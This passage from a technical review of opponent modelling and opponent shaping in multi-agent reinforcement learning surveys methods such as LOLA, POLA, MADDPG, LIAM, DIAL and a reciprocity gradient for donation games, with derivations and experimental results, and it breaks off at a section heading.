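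*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) derives an error bound with the same two parts for models of changing physical systems, whether the learner keeps a sliding window of data or clears its stored data at fixed intervals. Lin and colleagues use a sliding window by default, but they also consider two alternatives. Fitting to the latest batch alone gives noisy models. Fitting to the previous batch keeps the fitting data separate from the data used to improve the policy, but leaves the model one iteration behind.

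A learner can also give recent observations more weight, rather than discarding old ones entirely. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) does this when modelling a simulated user who adapts, and uses validation data to estimate how quickly the weights should fall off. A learner could choose its window for a peer similarly, by checking which length best predicts the peer's newest actions before adding them to the data.

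It also matters whether old behaviour will return. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a learner that favours recent data with a passive baseline in a control task whose dynamics changed partway through. When a permanent change cut the system's gain to 0.6 of its original value, favouring recent data lowered the score by 154 points, but when the gain was permanently cut to 0.5, it raised the score by 68. When the old dynamics kept returning, favouring recent data could lower the score by as much as 287 points. By analogy, a learner should keep old records of a peer that alternates between two strategies and drop those of a peer that has changed greatly and permanently.

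The analogy is limited because a peer, unlike a physical system, may change in response to the learner's policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) deals with adversaries whose behaviour depends on the learner's recent policies. Its algorithm holds the learner's policy fixed for a stretch of episodes and discards the data from the start of the stretch, before the adversary has settled. If the influence of earlier policies fades by a tenth with each episode, it takes 44 episodes to fall below 1%. The learner cannot improve its policy during that time, which is a drawback if episodes are scarce.

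### One model per peer or a shared one

A separate model for each peer can capture that peer's peculiarities, but the number of models grows with the population, and each model learns only from its own peer's data. A single network can instead model all the peers if it takes an embedding as an extra input. Each peer's embedding is a short list of numbers, fitted along with the network, that specifies which peer to imitate. The network learns what the peers have in common from all their data, and each additional peer adds only a few numbers.

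Lin and colleagues used a shared model in populations of 5 to 30 agents. Against peers that followed Stern Judging, the learner's payoff stayed between 93% and 95% of the full-cooperation reference at every population size. This was a mild test of sharing a model, since all the peers in that experiment followed the same rule.

A shared model still needs an embedding for each unfamiliar peer. *ToMCAT* (2025) computes one for an unknown teammate from the first 100 steps of an episode. These embeddings were not informative enough, especially early on, and the agent's advantage over one without them was not statistically significant. Given earlier data on the teammate, the agent identified the teammate's type almost with certainty from the start. *StratFormer* (2026) uses a transformer, a network that can weigh every part of a long history, to adapt to an opponent's past behaviour at test time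 without refitting its weights. This can only work for opponents similar enough to those in its training.

### When to refit and when to freeze

Lowe and colleagues update their model of the other agent with a single gradient step on the newest samples before each update of the learner. This takes little compute and lets the model track an agent that is changing, though the model always lags somewhat behind.

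Lin and colleagues instead alternate between fitting the surrogates and improving the policy. The learner plays a batch of real episodes, takes several fitting steps, then freezes the surrogates and improves its policy in virtual rollouts, which are simulated episodes where the surrogates stand in for the peers. A frozen surrogate's weights are fixed, but its output still depends on its input, so gradients can pass through it. Every policy step between two refits uses the same surrogates. Taking more policy steps per refit makes better use of each real episode, but it also moves the learner's policy further from the one that produced the data.

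If peers change slowly, the learner can refit less often, and if they do not change at all, it can fit once. The learner's ordinary play against Stern Judging covered too narrow a range of situations, so Lin and colleagues had it make random donations for 100 episodes, fitted the surrogates to the results and froze them for the rest of training. For a peer that changes abruptly, a jump in prediction error is a natural signal to refit. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) uses a running error estimate to identify strategy switches as they happen. A learner does not always need to know in advance how often its peer will switch. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that restarts itself as the opponent changes. Over K episodes with L policy switches, its shortfall against the paper's benchmark grows no faster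 than about √(LK), even though it never sees the opponent's actions.

### What behaviour cannot identify

Some facts about a peer stay hidden however much data the learner collects and however well it fits them.

Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so a learner cannot tell from a peer's behaviour which set the peer has. Permuting the units within a layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. So does doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out, if the network uses the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. This ambiguity does not matter to a learner that needs only the peer's reactions. For a learner that predicts the peer's next update, as in LOLA, permuting is also harmless, because a gradient step on the permuted network is the same step permuted. But rescaling can make the prediction wrong,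 because it changes how the step affects the peer's behaviour.

A record of a peer's behaviour may not show what the peer would do in situations that never arose. If two players have always cooperated, a peer that plays tit-for-tat and one that cooperates unconditionally will have produced identical records, even though the learner should keep cooperating with the first and defect against the second. A fitted network will still output a probability for what the peer does after a defection, but with no data on that situation, the probability comes from the network's starting weights and architecture.

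A surrogate may lack information that the peer observes privately. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) gives the example of poker, where a growing pot may mean that the opponent holds strong cards or that it is bluffing. Without access to the cards, a surrogate can at best match the opponent's average behaviour given the public information. Even when it matches this average, its derivative with respect to the learner's behaviour can be wrong. Suppose the learner and the peer are drivers who both slow down in rain, and the surrogate's only input is the learner's speed. The surrogate will fit the data well by predicting that the peer slows down whenever the learner does, and the learner will wrongly conclude that braking on a dry road will slow the peer.

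Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. A peer that always cooperates with a learner playing tit-for-tat may be maximising its own return or the sum of both players' returns. The two motives lead to the same actions now, but to different ones once the learner starts to defect. Doubling every reward also leaves the peer's best policy unchanged, but it doubles the peer's gradient and, if the peer is a naive learner, the size of its next step.

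### Models that only inform the learner's policy

In much of the work on opponent modelling, the learner's policy takes the model's description of a peer as an extra input. The learner never differentiates through the model to find out how the peer would respond, so a poor description lowers the learner's return somewhat but does not affect any estimate of its influence on the peer.

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) presents DRON, an early deep-learning example. DRON adds a second network to a Q-network, which estimates the return from each available action. The second network encodes features of the opponent's past play, such as how often it approached the learner or lost the ball. One version of DRON joins this encoding to that of the game state. Another uses it to weight the estimates of several expert networks, each of which can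 specialise in one kind of opponent. The encoding can be trained on returns alone or also on the opponent's actions or type.

He et al. tested DRON in a grid-world soccer game against an opponent that randomly chose an attacking or defensive mode before each game. They compared it with ordinary Q-networks, including specialists trained against only one mode.

| Learner | Average reward against attacker | Average reward against defender |
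|---|---|---|
| Q-network trained on attackers only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Q-network trained on defenders only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Q-network trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, joined encodings | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

When the ordinary network had to face both modes, its performance fell mostly against attackers and hardly at all against defenders. DRON recovered about three quarters of the loss against attackers.

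DPIQN, from *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), replaces the handmade features with raw images. Part of its network predicts the other agent's next action, using the likelihood loss for discrete actions, and the layer just before this prediction feeds into the Q-network. Training gives little weight to the Q-values while the predictions are poor, so the network learns to model the other agent before it learns to use that model. A recurrent version copes better with agents that change strategy during an episode.

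In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) examined where the benefit of such models comes from. Two agents competed for food on a grid where each saw only its surroundings, and the learner's model predicted the opponent's destination as a map of probabilities. Some ordinary Q-learning runs failed in three of the four configurations with one-step updates, but no runs with the model did. They then blanked out the map after training. The agent kept its advantage where food was dense, so the model had helped there mainly by making training more stable. The advantage disappeared against an opponent that only chased the learner, because it had no separate destination to infer.

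The model also had to be trained before the policy. When both started from scratch, the model's early predictions were noise, so the Q-network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them later. The training labels came from the full game state, including positions the learner could not observe during play.

### LIAM, which needs the peer's observations only in training

LIAM makes this split between training and play the centre of its design. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks together. At each step t, a recurrent encoder turns the learner's own observations and actions so far into an embedding z_t. A decoder then tries to reconstruct from z_t what the peer is observing, o_t, and what it is doing, a_t. Over an episode of H steps, the loss combines squared error for the observations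 with likelihood for the actions:

L = (1/H) Σ_t [ (f_o(z_t) − o_t)² − log f_π(a_t | z_t) ]

Here f_o and f_π are the decoder's two outputs. After training, the learner discards the decoder and keeps the encoder, which requires no data from the peer. The policy receives z_t alongside the learner's observation. In LIAM, only the reconstruction loss trains the encoder. In Papoudakis and Albrecht's earlier version for local information, the policy's training signal also adjusted it.

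Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative, a competitive and a mixed game, with ten fixed peer policies in each. In all three, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version that saw the peer's observations and actions during play than to those of a recurrent learner with no explicit model. In the cooperative game, each agent has to reach a landmark of its own colour, but only the other agent can see that colour. The learner tried different messages and watched how the peer reacted, and after ten steps LIAM's decoder identified both the learner's colour and the peer's actions with over 90% accuracy. Reconstructing only the peer's observations, or only its actions, gave significantly lower returns than reconstructing both.

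These returns are for peers drawn from the same ten policies that LIAM trained on, so they do not show how well it would perform with an unfamiliar policy. LIAM also needs the peer's actions to affect what the learner observes; otherwise the embedding settles on an average over all the peers. It needs no special access during play, but training requires the peer's observations, which a designer can normally supply only for its own training partners.

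### How accurate MADDPG's inferred policies had to be

MADDPG, the method of Lowe and colleagues, instead uses fitted models of peers to train each agent's critic, a network that estimates the agent's return from the observations and actions of all agents. To update the critic, the agent needs to know what every agent would do next, which normally requires the peers' policies. Lowe and colleagues replaced these policies with models fitted by the entropy-regularised loss above, but the agents still needed each other's observations.

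They tried this in a game with a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target but cannot move, and the listener can move but does not know the target. With the true policies, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for agents trained separately by a similar method. Inferred policies gave the same success rate, and learning was not significantly slower.

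The inferred policies were not especially accurate. Lowe and colleagues measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and found it "fairly large" for the speaker's model of the listener. The agents could learn despite this error because they use the surrogates only to supply the peers' next actions in the critic's training target. When an agent improves its own policy, it differentiates the critic with respect to its own action and takes the peers' actions from stored experience, so no gradient passes through a surrogate.

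The experiment therefore shows that rough predictions can be good enough for estimating returns, but it did not test the surrogates' derivatives. A surrogate that predicted the listener's average movement regardless of the speaker's message might still be somewhat useful to a critic. But its derivative with respect to the message would be zero, so a speaker that relied on it would get no gradient for choosing between messages.

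## Shaping another agent's learning through a fitted model

LOLA requires more of a surrogate than MADDPG does, because the learner differentiates with respect to the surrogate's weights to predict how the peer will learn. In the original LOLA paper, Foerster and colleagues had the learner fit an estimate θ̂₂ to the peer's recorded actions by maximum likelihood and use it wherever the LOLA update needs the true parameters θ₂.

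The learner keeps refitting the estimate to the most recent data because the peer is changing. The rest of the update stays the same.

### The cost of a fitted model in the Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues compared three kinds of agent pairs in the Coin Game, with 10 training runs for each. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. LOLA agents that knew each other's true parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and LOLA agents with fitted models about 60% of the time. The pairs with fitted models were also less stable.

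The drop from 80% to 60% means that the agents with fitted models kept only about a third of the gain from LOLA, measured in points per coin. If agents take their own colour a fraction s of the time, the pair earns 1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1 points per coin. That is 0.6 points at 80%, 0.2 at 60%, and 0 at 50%, which is the rate for agents that collect coins regardless of colour.

Foerster and colleagues attribute the loss to noise in the estimated parameters, which adds both variance and bias to the gradient. The bias arises because the score of an action averages to zero only if the action comes from the policy used to score it. Suppose a peer cooperates with probability 0.5 but its surrogate cooperates with probability 0.6. The average score is then 0.5/0.6 − 0.5/0.4, or about −0.42. A learner whose reward never varied would therefore wrongly estimate that the peer's policy affected its return.

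An agent cannot recover the exact weights of a peer's network from the peer's behaviour. Permuted weights do no harm, but other differences in how the surrogate encodes the policy can mislead the learner, even if the surrogate matches the peer's behaviour perfectly.

### Identical behaviour, different learning steps

Zhao and colleagues identified this problem and call LOLA "ill-specified" when the learner has to infer the peer's policy. A model with a single parameter is enough to show it. Suppose a peer cooperates with probability

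p = σ(kφ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The peer learns by adjusting φ, and k is a fixed constant of its design. Let g be the slope of the peer's return with respect to p. A small change in φ changes p by kp(1 − p) times as much, so the peer's gradient for φ is kp(1 − p)g. With a learning rate of 1, φ moves by this amount, and p moves by approximately

Δp ≈ k² [p(1 − p)]² g

At p = 0.5 this equals 0.0625k²g, so a surrogate with k = 3 predicts nine times as much movement as one with k = 1. Either value of k can produce any probability between 0 and 1, so both surrogates can fit the peer's behaviour exactly, and more data would not help the learner choose between them.

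The choice can reverse the learner's update. In the favour game, the shaping term was 0.84 when agent 2 stored its probability of offering a favour directly. If agent 2 stores φ instead, the term becomes 0.84k²/16. The full LOLA gradient is then −0.45 at k = 1, −0.03 at k = 3 and +0.34 at k = 4, so agent 1 would return fewer favours if its surrogate had k = 3 but more if it had k = 4.

With only one parameter, a wrong k has the same effect as a wrong look-ahead rate, so the learner could compensate by tuning η. With several parameters this may be impossible, because the encoding can also change the direction of the step. The linear transformation that Zhao and colleagues applied to memory-one policies is an example. They started with one parameter for each of the five situations, the log-odds of cooperating, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then changed the effect of one parameter. The new parameters can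 still represent every policy, but raising the changed one by 1 now adds 1 to the log-odds of cooperating after a round in which only the agent cooperated, and subtracts 2 from the log-odds in each of the other four situations.

Suppose the peer would gain 1 point per unit from lowering its log-odds in any of the five situations. With the ordinary table and a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the log-odds in each situation by 0.01. With the altered table, the slope for the special parameter is −1 + 4 × 2 = +7, so the step raises that parameter by 0.07. The log-odds after a round in which the peer alone cooperated therefore rise by 0.07, even though the peer would have gained by lowering them, while the log-odds in the other four situations fall by 0.15. No choice of look-ahead rate makes one of these steps match the other.

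### Penalising changes in the policy instead of the parameters

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, starts from another description of a gradient step. An ordinary gradient step maximises a straight-line approximation of the return minus a penalty on the squared distance between the old and new parameters. Since the penalty measures distance in parameters, re-encoding the policy changes the step. POLA penalises the distance between the old and new *policies* instead. In its ideal form, the learner chooses new parameters θ₁′ to maximise

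V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β_out D(π_θ₁ ‖ π_θ₁′)

The peer's predicted response to θ₁′ is the θ₂′ that maximises

V₂(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β_in D(π_θ₂ ‖ π_θ₂′)

D measures how far apart two policies are, such as by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over situations. The weights β_out and β_in set how strongly the penalties keep each agent close to its old policy. Replacing both penalties with squared distances between parameters, and both returns with linear approximations, gives LOLA again.

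In the one-parameter example with g = 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, the proximal step moves the peer from 0.5 to about 0.525, regardless of k. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 would move it to 0.506 at k = 1 and 0.556 at k = 3.

Zhao and colleagues proved that ideal POLA is invariant to parameterisation, meaning that if two sets of starting parameters encode the same pair of policies, the learner's updated policy is the same for both. This holds because parameters enter both maximisation problems only through the policies they encode, so the same policies give the same problems and hence the same solutions.

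The proof assumes that each problem has a unique solution. Strictly, this is false for neural networks, since many sets of weights encode any given policy. Ties between such sets are harmless because the policy is the same. But if two different policies tie for the maximum, the theorem does not determine which one the learner will choose. The surrogate must also be able to represent the policies that the peer could move to. A surrogate that receives only the last round as input cannot represent a peer learning to hold a grudge for ten rounds, however the learner penalises its steps.

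### Outer POLA and POLA-DiCE

Solving these problems exactly is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues tested two approximations.

Outer POLA applies the policy penalty only to the learner's update and repeats small steps until the learner's policy settles. The predicted peer takes a single gradient step on its parameters, as in LOLA. Outer POLA therefore corrects for the learner's encoding, but its prediction still depends on the surrogate's encoding. It also needs exact returns, which limits it to small games.

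POLA-DiCE estimates returns from simulated episodes, applies both penalties, and takes a fixed number of gradient steps for each agent. In the larger experiments, the learner usually took 200 steps per update and the predicted peer only two, because each of the peer's steps requires new episodes and more memory for the chain of derivatives.

Two steps give little invariance because the penalty has zero slope at the peer's starting policy, so the first step is an ordinary gradient step and the penalty affects only the second. In the one-parameter example, with a step size of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, the predicted movement at k = 3 is nine times that at k = 1 after one step, about eight times after two, and about 1.1 times after a hundred.

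### Tests with memory-one policies

Zhao and colleagues first tested Outer POLA in the prisoner's dilemma with exact returns and true parameters. They ran each setting 20 times. These are the average probabilities of cooperating at the end of training, for payoffs equivalent to those of the LOLA paper:

| Method and policy encoding | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the other agent had | Only this agent had | Neither had |
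|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, ordinary table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, altered table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, ordinary table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, altered table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

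With the altered table, LOLA agents cooperated only after a round in which they alone had cooperated, the one situation in which the log-odds rose in the calculation above. They also defected in the first round, so two such agents never reach that situation. Outer POLA agents reciprocated with all three encodings, though less strictly with the neural network and the altered table. Their reciprocation also weakened when the benefit of cooperating was smallest. In that setting, agents with the altered table cooperated only 29% of the time after a round in which only the other agent had cooperated.

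These runs also varied the encoding of the agents' own policies, so the results do not isolate the effect of the surrogate's encoding. Another experiment isolated that effect by using ordinary tables for all agents' policies and changing only the encoding of their models of each other. Zhao and colleagues assumed unlimited data for fitting, so every surrogate matched its peer's behaviour. The predicted peer took 100 to 200 proximal steps in the POLA runs.

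| Method and surrogate encoding | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the other agent had | Only this agent had | Neither had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, ordinary table | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, altered table | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| POLA, ordinary table | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
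| POLA, altered table | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The altered table here differed slightly but again only re-encoded the same policies. LOLA agents with these surrogates mostly defected, even though the surrogates matched behaviour perfectly. A good fit is therefore not enough for LOLA to work.

Neural-network surrogates, the usual kind, caused LOLA no trouble. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the peer's predicted step is usually towards defection in every situation, whatever the encoding, while the learner itself has to discover reciprocity, and its update is more easily disrupted. The altered tables are also deliberately awkward encodings that nobody would choose for a surrogate. The experiment shows that encoding can make LOLA fail, but it is not evidence that encoding caused most of the loss in the Coin Game, where sampling noise and imperfect fits were also present.

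### Tests with long memories and in the Coin Game

In the next test, agents in the prisoner's dilemma could base their moves on the entire history. Their policies were recurrent networks with 64 hidden units, and each episode lasted 50 rounds. Over 10 runs, POLA-DiCE pairs almost always cooperated, while LOLA-DiCE pairs often learned to defect. Seven other look-ahead rates did not make LOLA-DiCE cooperate more consistently, so a badly chosen rate probably does not explain the difference. The POLA-DiCE agents' cooperation was conditional, since they defected with high probability against a player that always defects. Agents that used fitted models instead of their opponent's true parameters behaved much the same.

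In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE pairs came close to the maximum cooperative score of a third of a point per step. Pairs with fitted models cooperated slightly less, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to fitting noise. The runs with fitted models used four learning steps for the predicted peer instead of two, to make the update less dependent on the surrogate's encoding.

Between one set of policy updates and the next, each agent fitted its model to data from 200 batches of 2,000 episodes, or 20 million moves by its peer, whose policy stayed fixed throughout. An agent that met an independently owned peer would be unlikely to get that much data or to find the peer's policy fixed for that long. POLA performed well with fitted models in these games, but Zhao and colleagues did not report LOLA with fitted models in either of them, so one cannot tell how much of POLA's success came from its invariance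 and how much from the data.

LOLA-DiCE agents in these Coin Game runs quickly learned to always defect, even with true parameters, whereas the original LOLA agents had taken 80% of coins in their own colour. The two results are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues had corrected the tie-breaking bug, used a different gradient estimator, played shorter episodes, and trained larger networks of a different recurrent type. The original gap between 80% and 60% is also only a rough guide to how much fitting a model lowers that share, since both figures come from the faulty code.

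### What a learner with POLA still has to know

A POLA learner with a fitted surrogate still needs a simulator for its virtual rollouts. Zhao and colleagues gave it the true rules of the game, but they suggest that a learned model of the environment could be used instead. The learner also needs the peer's objective to predict what the peer will learn. In the experiments, it estimated the peer's value function from the peer's actual rewards.

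Invariance also does not make the prediction correct. If the real peer in the one-parameter example learns by gradient ascent at a rate of 1, it will move to 0.506 or 0.556 depending on its k, while POLA predicts 0.525 in both cases. A gradient learner's next step depends on its encoding, so a prediction that ignores the encoding must be wrong for some peers. POLA removes the arbitrary effect of the learner's choice of surrogate, but the learner still does not know the peer's actual learning rule. Two POLA agents also mispredict each other, because each assumes that the other is only improving its own return when the other is shaping too.

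*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* includes a harder test with far less data. Lee and colleagues entered LOLA and Outer POLA, both with fitted models, in a prisoner's dilemma tournament of nine learning methods. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and updated after every match, so a learner saw only 20 new moves before each update. LOLA and Outer POLA fitted their models of the peer with 50 gradient steps after the first match and one after each later match. Both methods still received the peer's payoffs, computed exact returns from the fitted model, and assumed a naive peer.

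LOLA came second, with an average of 1.96 points a round, and Outer POLA came fifth, with 1.79. (Mutual cooperation gave 3.) Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 2.90 and the learner 2.60, which is close to mutual cooperation, while Outer POLA averaged 3.75 and the learner 1.26. When each method played copies of itself, LOLA did better, scoring 0.43 to Outer POLA's 0.06 on a scale where the worst method in self-play scores 0 and the best tournament entrant scores 1.

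The cooperation between POLA agents in the earlier experiments did not carry over to the tournament. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the reason, because Lee and colleagues had reproduced the published Outer POLA results with their code. The small amount of data is a more plausible reason, although the tournament also used different payoffs.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids the encoding problem in another way. It treats LOLA as one case of a more general method, in which a learner differentiates through the update of any internal state that governs the peer's behaviour. If that state is the peer's beliefs instead of its weights, the learner has only a few numbers to track, and Bayes' rule provides a formula for how they change. The learner no longer has to guess an encoding, but it has to assume that the peer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

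### Shaping over several updates with Meta-MAPG

LOLA usually looks one update ahead. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which trains an agent's starting policy to do well over a whole series of updates by both agents. Its gradient has three parts: the ordinary policy gradient, a term for how the starting policy affects the agent's own later learning, and a term for how it affects the peer's. The third part plays the same role as LOLA's shaping term and also needs the peer's parameters, but only during training. Afterwards, the agent adapts to new peers from its own observations and rewards.

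Kim and colleagues tested a version of Meta-MAPG with fitted models. At each point in the series, the agent fits a surrogate to the latest episodes by maximum likelihood. It then applies a predicted learning step to the surrogate, at an assumed learning rate, and uses DiCE to track how its own starting policy affected that step. They tried this in the prisoner's dilemma against peers whose initial policies ranged from mostly cooperative to mostly defecting. Over 10 runs, this version did better than a method without the third part of the gradient, but worse than Meta-MAPG with true parameters.

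These peers stored their policies as tables of five numbers, one for each situation, so they had no redundant weights that could distort the estimate. The loss more likely came from noise. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of inferring the peer's future parameters from its actions alone, and an error in the first surrogate affects every later prediction in the series.

Such errors affect an important part of the gradient. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested the parts of Meta-MAPG separately. In Stag Hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone, ordinary policy gradients led to cooperation from 27.0% of starting points and full Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. The gain came from the part that accounts for the peer's learning. In the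 prisoner's dilemma, methods that included this part reached cooperation in 32–37% of cases, compared with 8% both for ordinary policy gradients and for accounting only for the agent's own learning.

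## Differentiating through agents that respond but do not learn

A peer with a fixed policy can still change its behaviour in response to the learner, because its input depends on what the learner has done. If the peer observes o₂ and takes the action a₂ = π₂(o₂), the chain rule gives

da₂/dθ₁ = (∂π₂/∂o₂) · (do₂/dθ₁)

The first factor is how strongly the peer responds to its input, and the second is how the learner affects that input. The learner can compute both without knowing the peer's reward function or learning rule. LOLA's shaping term is zero here because the peer takes no learning step.

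The surrogate's encoding no longer matters either, so the altered tables that made LOLA fail in Zhao and colleagues' experiments would not cause a problem here. But the surrogate must reproduce how the peer responds to small changes in its input, including in situations the learner has rarely visited.

### Gradients through a message

In the shortest chain of this kind, one agent sends a message and another acts on it. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) for teams that share a reward. During training, the sender's output goes straight into the receiver's network as a real number, so backpropagation can carry the receiver's error back to the sender. After training, each message is a single bit, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. The training channel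 adds noise to the number and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This pushes messages towards the two extremes, so little changes when the agents switch to bits.

A small example from the same paper shows why the gradient helps. Two agents each see a random bit, and the team wins or loses a point depending on both bits and on the receiver's action. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, the sender's average reward is zero whatever it sends, so ordinary Q-learning gives it no reason to prefer any message. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did in each episode, so the contributions from different episodes do not cancel. In a harder task, two agents had to tell each other a handwritten digit, one bit at a time. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while agents that chose messages by Q-learning failed.

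*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) uses DIAL to compare several ways of turning messages into discrete symbols without blocking the gradient. Backpropagation Through Agents, a 2024 method by Li, Zhao and colleagues, passes gradients back from agents that act later to those that act earlier. Like DIAL, it relies on centralised training, in which one designer has every agent's network.

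In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the sender and receiver no longer share a reward. The sender increases its own return by differentiating through the receiver's response, but a receiver with other interests may ignore the messages. The method therefore includes constraints under which the receiver gains by heeding the messages. One of the paper's lemmas assumes that the sender can access the receiver's policy and observation.

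### From a donation to a later donor

Lin and colleagues introduced the reciprocity gradient in 2026, extending this idea to chains through several self-interested agents. In their donation game, the donor sees the recipient's reputation and gives an amount a between 0 and 1, which lowers the donor's payoff by c·a and raises the recipient's by b·a. The recipient publicly rates the donor, also between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation summarises the ratings it has received, for example as their average. Giving a rating does not directly change the rater's payoff. Each agent has one policy for donating and another for rating.

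Suppose the learner donates to agent 2, then receives a donation from agent 1, then donates to agent 1, and that reputation is the latest rating. If the learner gives agent 2 slightly more, agent 2 rates the learner higher, and agent 1 sees that rating and gives more. Let agent 2's rating rise by 0.8 per unit donated, and agent 1's donation by 0.9 per unit of reputation. With b = 2 and c = 1, each extra unit given to agent 2 lowers the learner's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 through agent 1's larger donation.

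The chain continues through the learner's own policies. If the learner's ratings rise by 0.6 per unit received, and its donations by 0.5 per unit of the recipient's reputation, it will rate agent 1 more highly and then give it 0.72 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22 more. The net gain is still about 0.22 per unit, so the gradient points towards a larger first donation. Without the learner's extra giving, the first donation would be worthwhile whenever the product of the two peers' slopes exceeded c/b, the threshold for reciprocity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

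Lin and colleagues checked the calculation on this sequence of meetings with three agents. Each agent had two small networks with random weights, one for donating and one for rating. The learner gave 0.5030 to agent 2 and received a rating of 0.3931. Agent 1 then gave the learner 0.5591. The learner rated agent 1 at 0.4655 and gave it 0.5002, so the learner's return was −0.5030 + 2 × 0.5591 − 0.5002 = 0.1150.

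Automatic differentiation gave a gradient of 0.010034 for one of the learner's weights. Raising that weight by 0.0001 and replaying the episode gave an estimate of 0.010133, about 1% higher. Rounding is enough to explain the gap. In single precision, the default in PyTorch, which the experiment used, numbers near 0.115 are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The estimate can therefore change only in steps of about 0.000075, and the gap is 1.3 steps. The check, which did not involve surrogates, confirms that the gradient passes from agent to agent when the learner has the peers' true functions.

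### The recursion over reputations

In longer games, a change in one agent's reputation spreads to others. Write s_i for agent i's reputation. Its total effect on agent j's reputation is

ds_j/ds_i = ∂s_j/∂s_i + Σ_k (∂s_j/∂s_k) · (ds_k/ds_i)

where k runs over all agents other than i and j. The first term is the direct effect. Agent j reads i's reputation before giving to i, then i rates j for the donation, and the rating enters j's reputation. If a is the donation and σ the rating, the direct effect is the product of three slopes:

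∂s_j/∂s_i = (∂s_j/∂σ) · (∂σ/∂a) · (∂a/∂s_i)

The sum covers effects that reach j through some other agent k. Each ds_k/ds_i satisfies the same equation, so repeated substitution produces one term for every chain of agents from i to j. The number of chains that visit no agent twice is five with four agents and about 8 × 10²⁹ with 30, although a given episode contains only the chains whose meetings happen in the right order.

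Backpropagation avoids listing the chains by working backwards through the episode and keeping a running derivative for each quantity, so the work grows with the number of meetings. If raters also consider the recipient's standing, as in Stern Judging, each rating depends on one more quantity.

The learner's two policies enter this network at different points. The learner's donations affect its own reputation, and its ratings affect everyone else's. In the experiments, the gradient for the rating policy was about 4% as large as the gradient for the donation policy. When Lin and colleagues trained both together, they gave the rating policy a learning rate 100 times higher than the donation policy's.

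### Playing, fitting and updating

When surrogates replace the peers' true functions, the learner repeats the three phases outlined earlier. It plays with the real peers, fits the surrogates, and then updates its policies in virtual rollouts with the surrogates frozen. For each peer, it fits one surrogate to the peer's donations and another to the peer's ratings. Each virtual rollout replays the recorded meetings, with the surrogates supplying the peers' choices and the learner's current policies supplying its own. The learner then differentiates its simulated return through the whole episode.

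Replaying the recorded meetings introduces no bias, because the pairing of agents does not depend on any agent's policy. This would not hold in a game where agents choose their partners. The main experiment used data from 1,000 real episodes for 10,000 policy updates.

The learner needs to know b, c and the formula that turns ratings into reputations, though it never sees a peer's weights. Lin and colleagues cite online marketplaces and gig-work platforms as motivation. Such a platform may keep its formula secret, and the learner would then have to model the formula too.

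### Results with true functions and with surrogates

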